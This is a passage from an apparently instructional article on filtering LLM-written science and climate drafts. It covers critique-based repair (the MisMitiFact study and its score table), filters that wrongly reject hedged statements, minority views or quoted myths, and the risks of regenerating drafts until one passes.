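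Giving the second filter different evidence seems more promising. Without sources, all three of Zhou and Lin's models accepted the same 10 of 190 false science claims. When the models had the relevant abstracts, no false claim was accepted by all three. If the first filter uses a model to judge whether a draft sounds right, the second should compare the draft with the cited page rather than repeat that check with another model.

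### Repairing a draft with critiques

A rejected draft may need only one correction. Xu, Zhang and Deng (2025), in *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques*, built a system called MisMitiFact that repairs rebuttals of false health claims. It works in three steps:

1. A language model receives the false claim and the evidence, and writes a rebuttal.
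2. Three small models check the rebuttal's numbers, names and topic. Each writes a short critique, such as "122,494 is not correct, the correct number is 7,636".
3. The language model rewrites the rebuttal using the critiques.

The researchers trained the small models using articles by fact-checkers. For one training example, they took a correct explanation of how many people sleep rough in Australia and swapped in another number from the same evidence, the total number of homeless people. This teaches the model to catch a real figure that doesn't apply to the claim, such as the IPCC's figure for 2°C of warming in a sentence about today's climate.

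The table compares MisMitiFact with a simpler system that gave the same language models the evidence but no critiques. GPT-4o mini produced or helped produce all the scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. "Faithfulness" measures how well a rebuttal sticks to the evidence, and "refutation" measures how well it counters the false claim.

| Claims and model | Faithfulness | Refutation | Overall |
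|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, Vicuna | 0.890 → 0.881 | 0.777 → 0.716 | 0.844 → 0.838 |
| Public health, LLaMA 2 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.781 → 0.711 | 0.813 → 0.810 |
| Covid vaccines, Vicuna | 0.814 → 0.840 | 0.763 → 0.690 | 0.830 → 0.840 |
| Covid vaccines, LLaMA 2 | 0.743 → 0.815 | 0.727 → 0.717 | 0.751 → 0.804 |

Faithfulness improved in three of the four settings, but refutation got worse in all four. A rebuttal that repeats the evidence carefully but doesn't clearly say that the claim is false does only part of its job. The overall score rose noticeably in only one setting. Supplying the evidence made a much bigger difference, raising the simpler system's overall score by 0.09 to 0.21.

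Xu and colleagues don't report how good the first drafts were before the critiques, so the table compares two systems rather than the same text before and after repair. Both language models are also old and weak by current standards. The clearest advantage was speed. The small models wrote 5.6 times as many critiques per second as LLaMA 2 did when criticising its own drafts. The topic critic was the least reliable of the three. GPT-4o mini rated that critic's accuracy at 2.93 out of 5 for Vicuna's rebuttals about Covid vaccines, compared with 4.98 for the number critic.

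An editor can do something similar manually by pasting the flagged sentence and the source passage into a prompt and asking the model to change only that sentence. The editor should then run the whole draft through the filter again, because a rewrite may weaken a sentence that was fine before.

### Good texts that filters reject

Wrongful rejections don't fall evenly on all good drafts. Three kinds of text are especially at risk.

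Accurate statements of uncertainty can look like denial or weak writing. The CARDS labels, listed in *Augmented CARDS* (2024), include the claims that extreme weather isn't increasing and that climate science is uncertain. A classifier could easily mistake the IPCC's low confidence in a trend in hurricane numbers for one of these myths. Model judges may add to the problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that included expressions of certainty or doubt, especially doubt. A filter with this bias would favour overconfident drafts.

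A filter may wrongly flag accurate reports of minority scientific views, because a claim check usually compares them with a consensus source. Another CARDS label covers the claim that climate sensitivity is low. A draft might accurately report that one study estimates less warming from doubled carbon dioxide than the IPCC does, name the study and give the IPCC's range. The draft would be correct, but its main claim would match the label and contradict the consensus source. Some climate policies are flawed, but CARDS also has a label for claims that they are, so accurate criticism of them may be flagged too.

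A correction has to mention the myth it corrects. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested whether models can distinguish asserting a false claim from quoting it to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook the quotation for an assertion in 23.44 percent of the texts that countered misinformation. Newer models probably do better, but keyword rules and small classifiers may not.

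The overall false-alarm rate can hide such problems. In the invented example, suppose 50 of the 900 good drafts quote a myth to correct it, and the filter rejects 15 of these and 30 of the other 850. The overall rate would still be 5 percent, but it would be 30 percent for corrections and less than 4 percent for the other good drafts.

An editor can check the filter for bias by reading all 125 rejected drafts, without seeing the filter's reasons at first, and marking each as faulty or good. The editor then sorts the good ones by whether they contain a hedge, a minority view, a quoted myth or none of these. If one kind turns up far more often among the rejected drafts than among the accepted ones, the filter probably has a bias.

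An editor can also test the filter for bias before using it. They can write pairs of correct texts that differ in one respect, such as a correction that quotes the myth and one that only states the fact, and compare how often each version passes. Allaham and colleagues found this kind of bias by comparing their model's labels with the experts'. The model tended to flag accurate statements about harm to animals and plants, probably because its training data contained too few examples.

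Adding an exception often fixes the problem. The editor can instruct a model judge to accept a text that reports a false claim if the text attributes the claim and identifies it as false. The editor can also specify that the text must keep the uncertainty expressed in its source. Because exceptions can also let faulty drafts through, the editor should measure recall again afterwards.

When the drafts are examples for training another model, a developer can keep the doubtful ones and give them less weight instead of rejecting them. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) describes this approach.

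### Repair, regenerate or ask an expert

The best response to a rejection depends on what is wrong and whether anyone already knows the right answer.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A refusal, a broken-off text or an answer to another question | Regenerate, and make the request more specific if it happens again |
| One wrong number, name or reference, with the right passage at hand | Repair the sentence and check the draft again |
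| "May" in place of a settled finding, or the wrong confidence term | Repair it by copying the wording from the answer key |
| A slant or omission that affects the whole text | Change the prompt and regenerate |
| Sources that disagree, or a minority view that the filter rejects | Ask an expert |
| A claim that science itself is unreliable, or that a policy won't work | Ask an expert |

The last row reflects a result from *ClimateCheck 2026*, in which systems were best at refuting claims that climate impacts aren't bad, and worst at refuting claims that solutions won't work or that the science is unreliable. Many claims about solutions depend on values or economics, and a scientific abstract is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts the science. The organisers suggest sending such claims to a person.

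It is tempting to automate regeneration, so that the model keeps writing until a draft passes. This works well when most drafts are good. But suppose, in another invented example, that a question is so obscure that 90 percent of the drafts are faulty. The filter accepts 20 percent of the faulty drafts and 95 percent of the good ones, so the share of accepted drafts that are faulty is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.65

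The first draft to pass is then more likely to be wrong than right, and the draft doesn't show how many others failed before it. Limiting the number of attempts prevents only some of these errors. Each draft has a 27.5 percent chance of passing, so if the drafts are independent, about 53 percent of such questions end without an accepted draft after two attempts, and about 38 percent after three. Those questions should go to an expert with the rejected drafts, because differences between the drafts often show which fact the model lacks.
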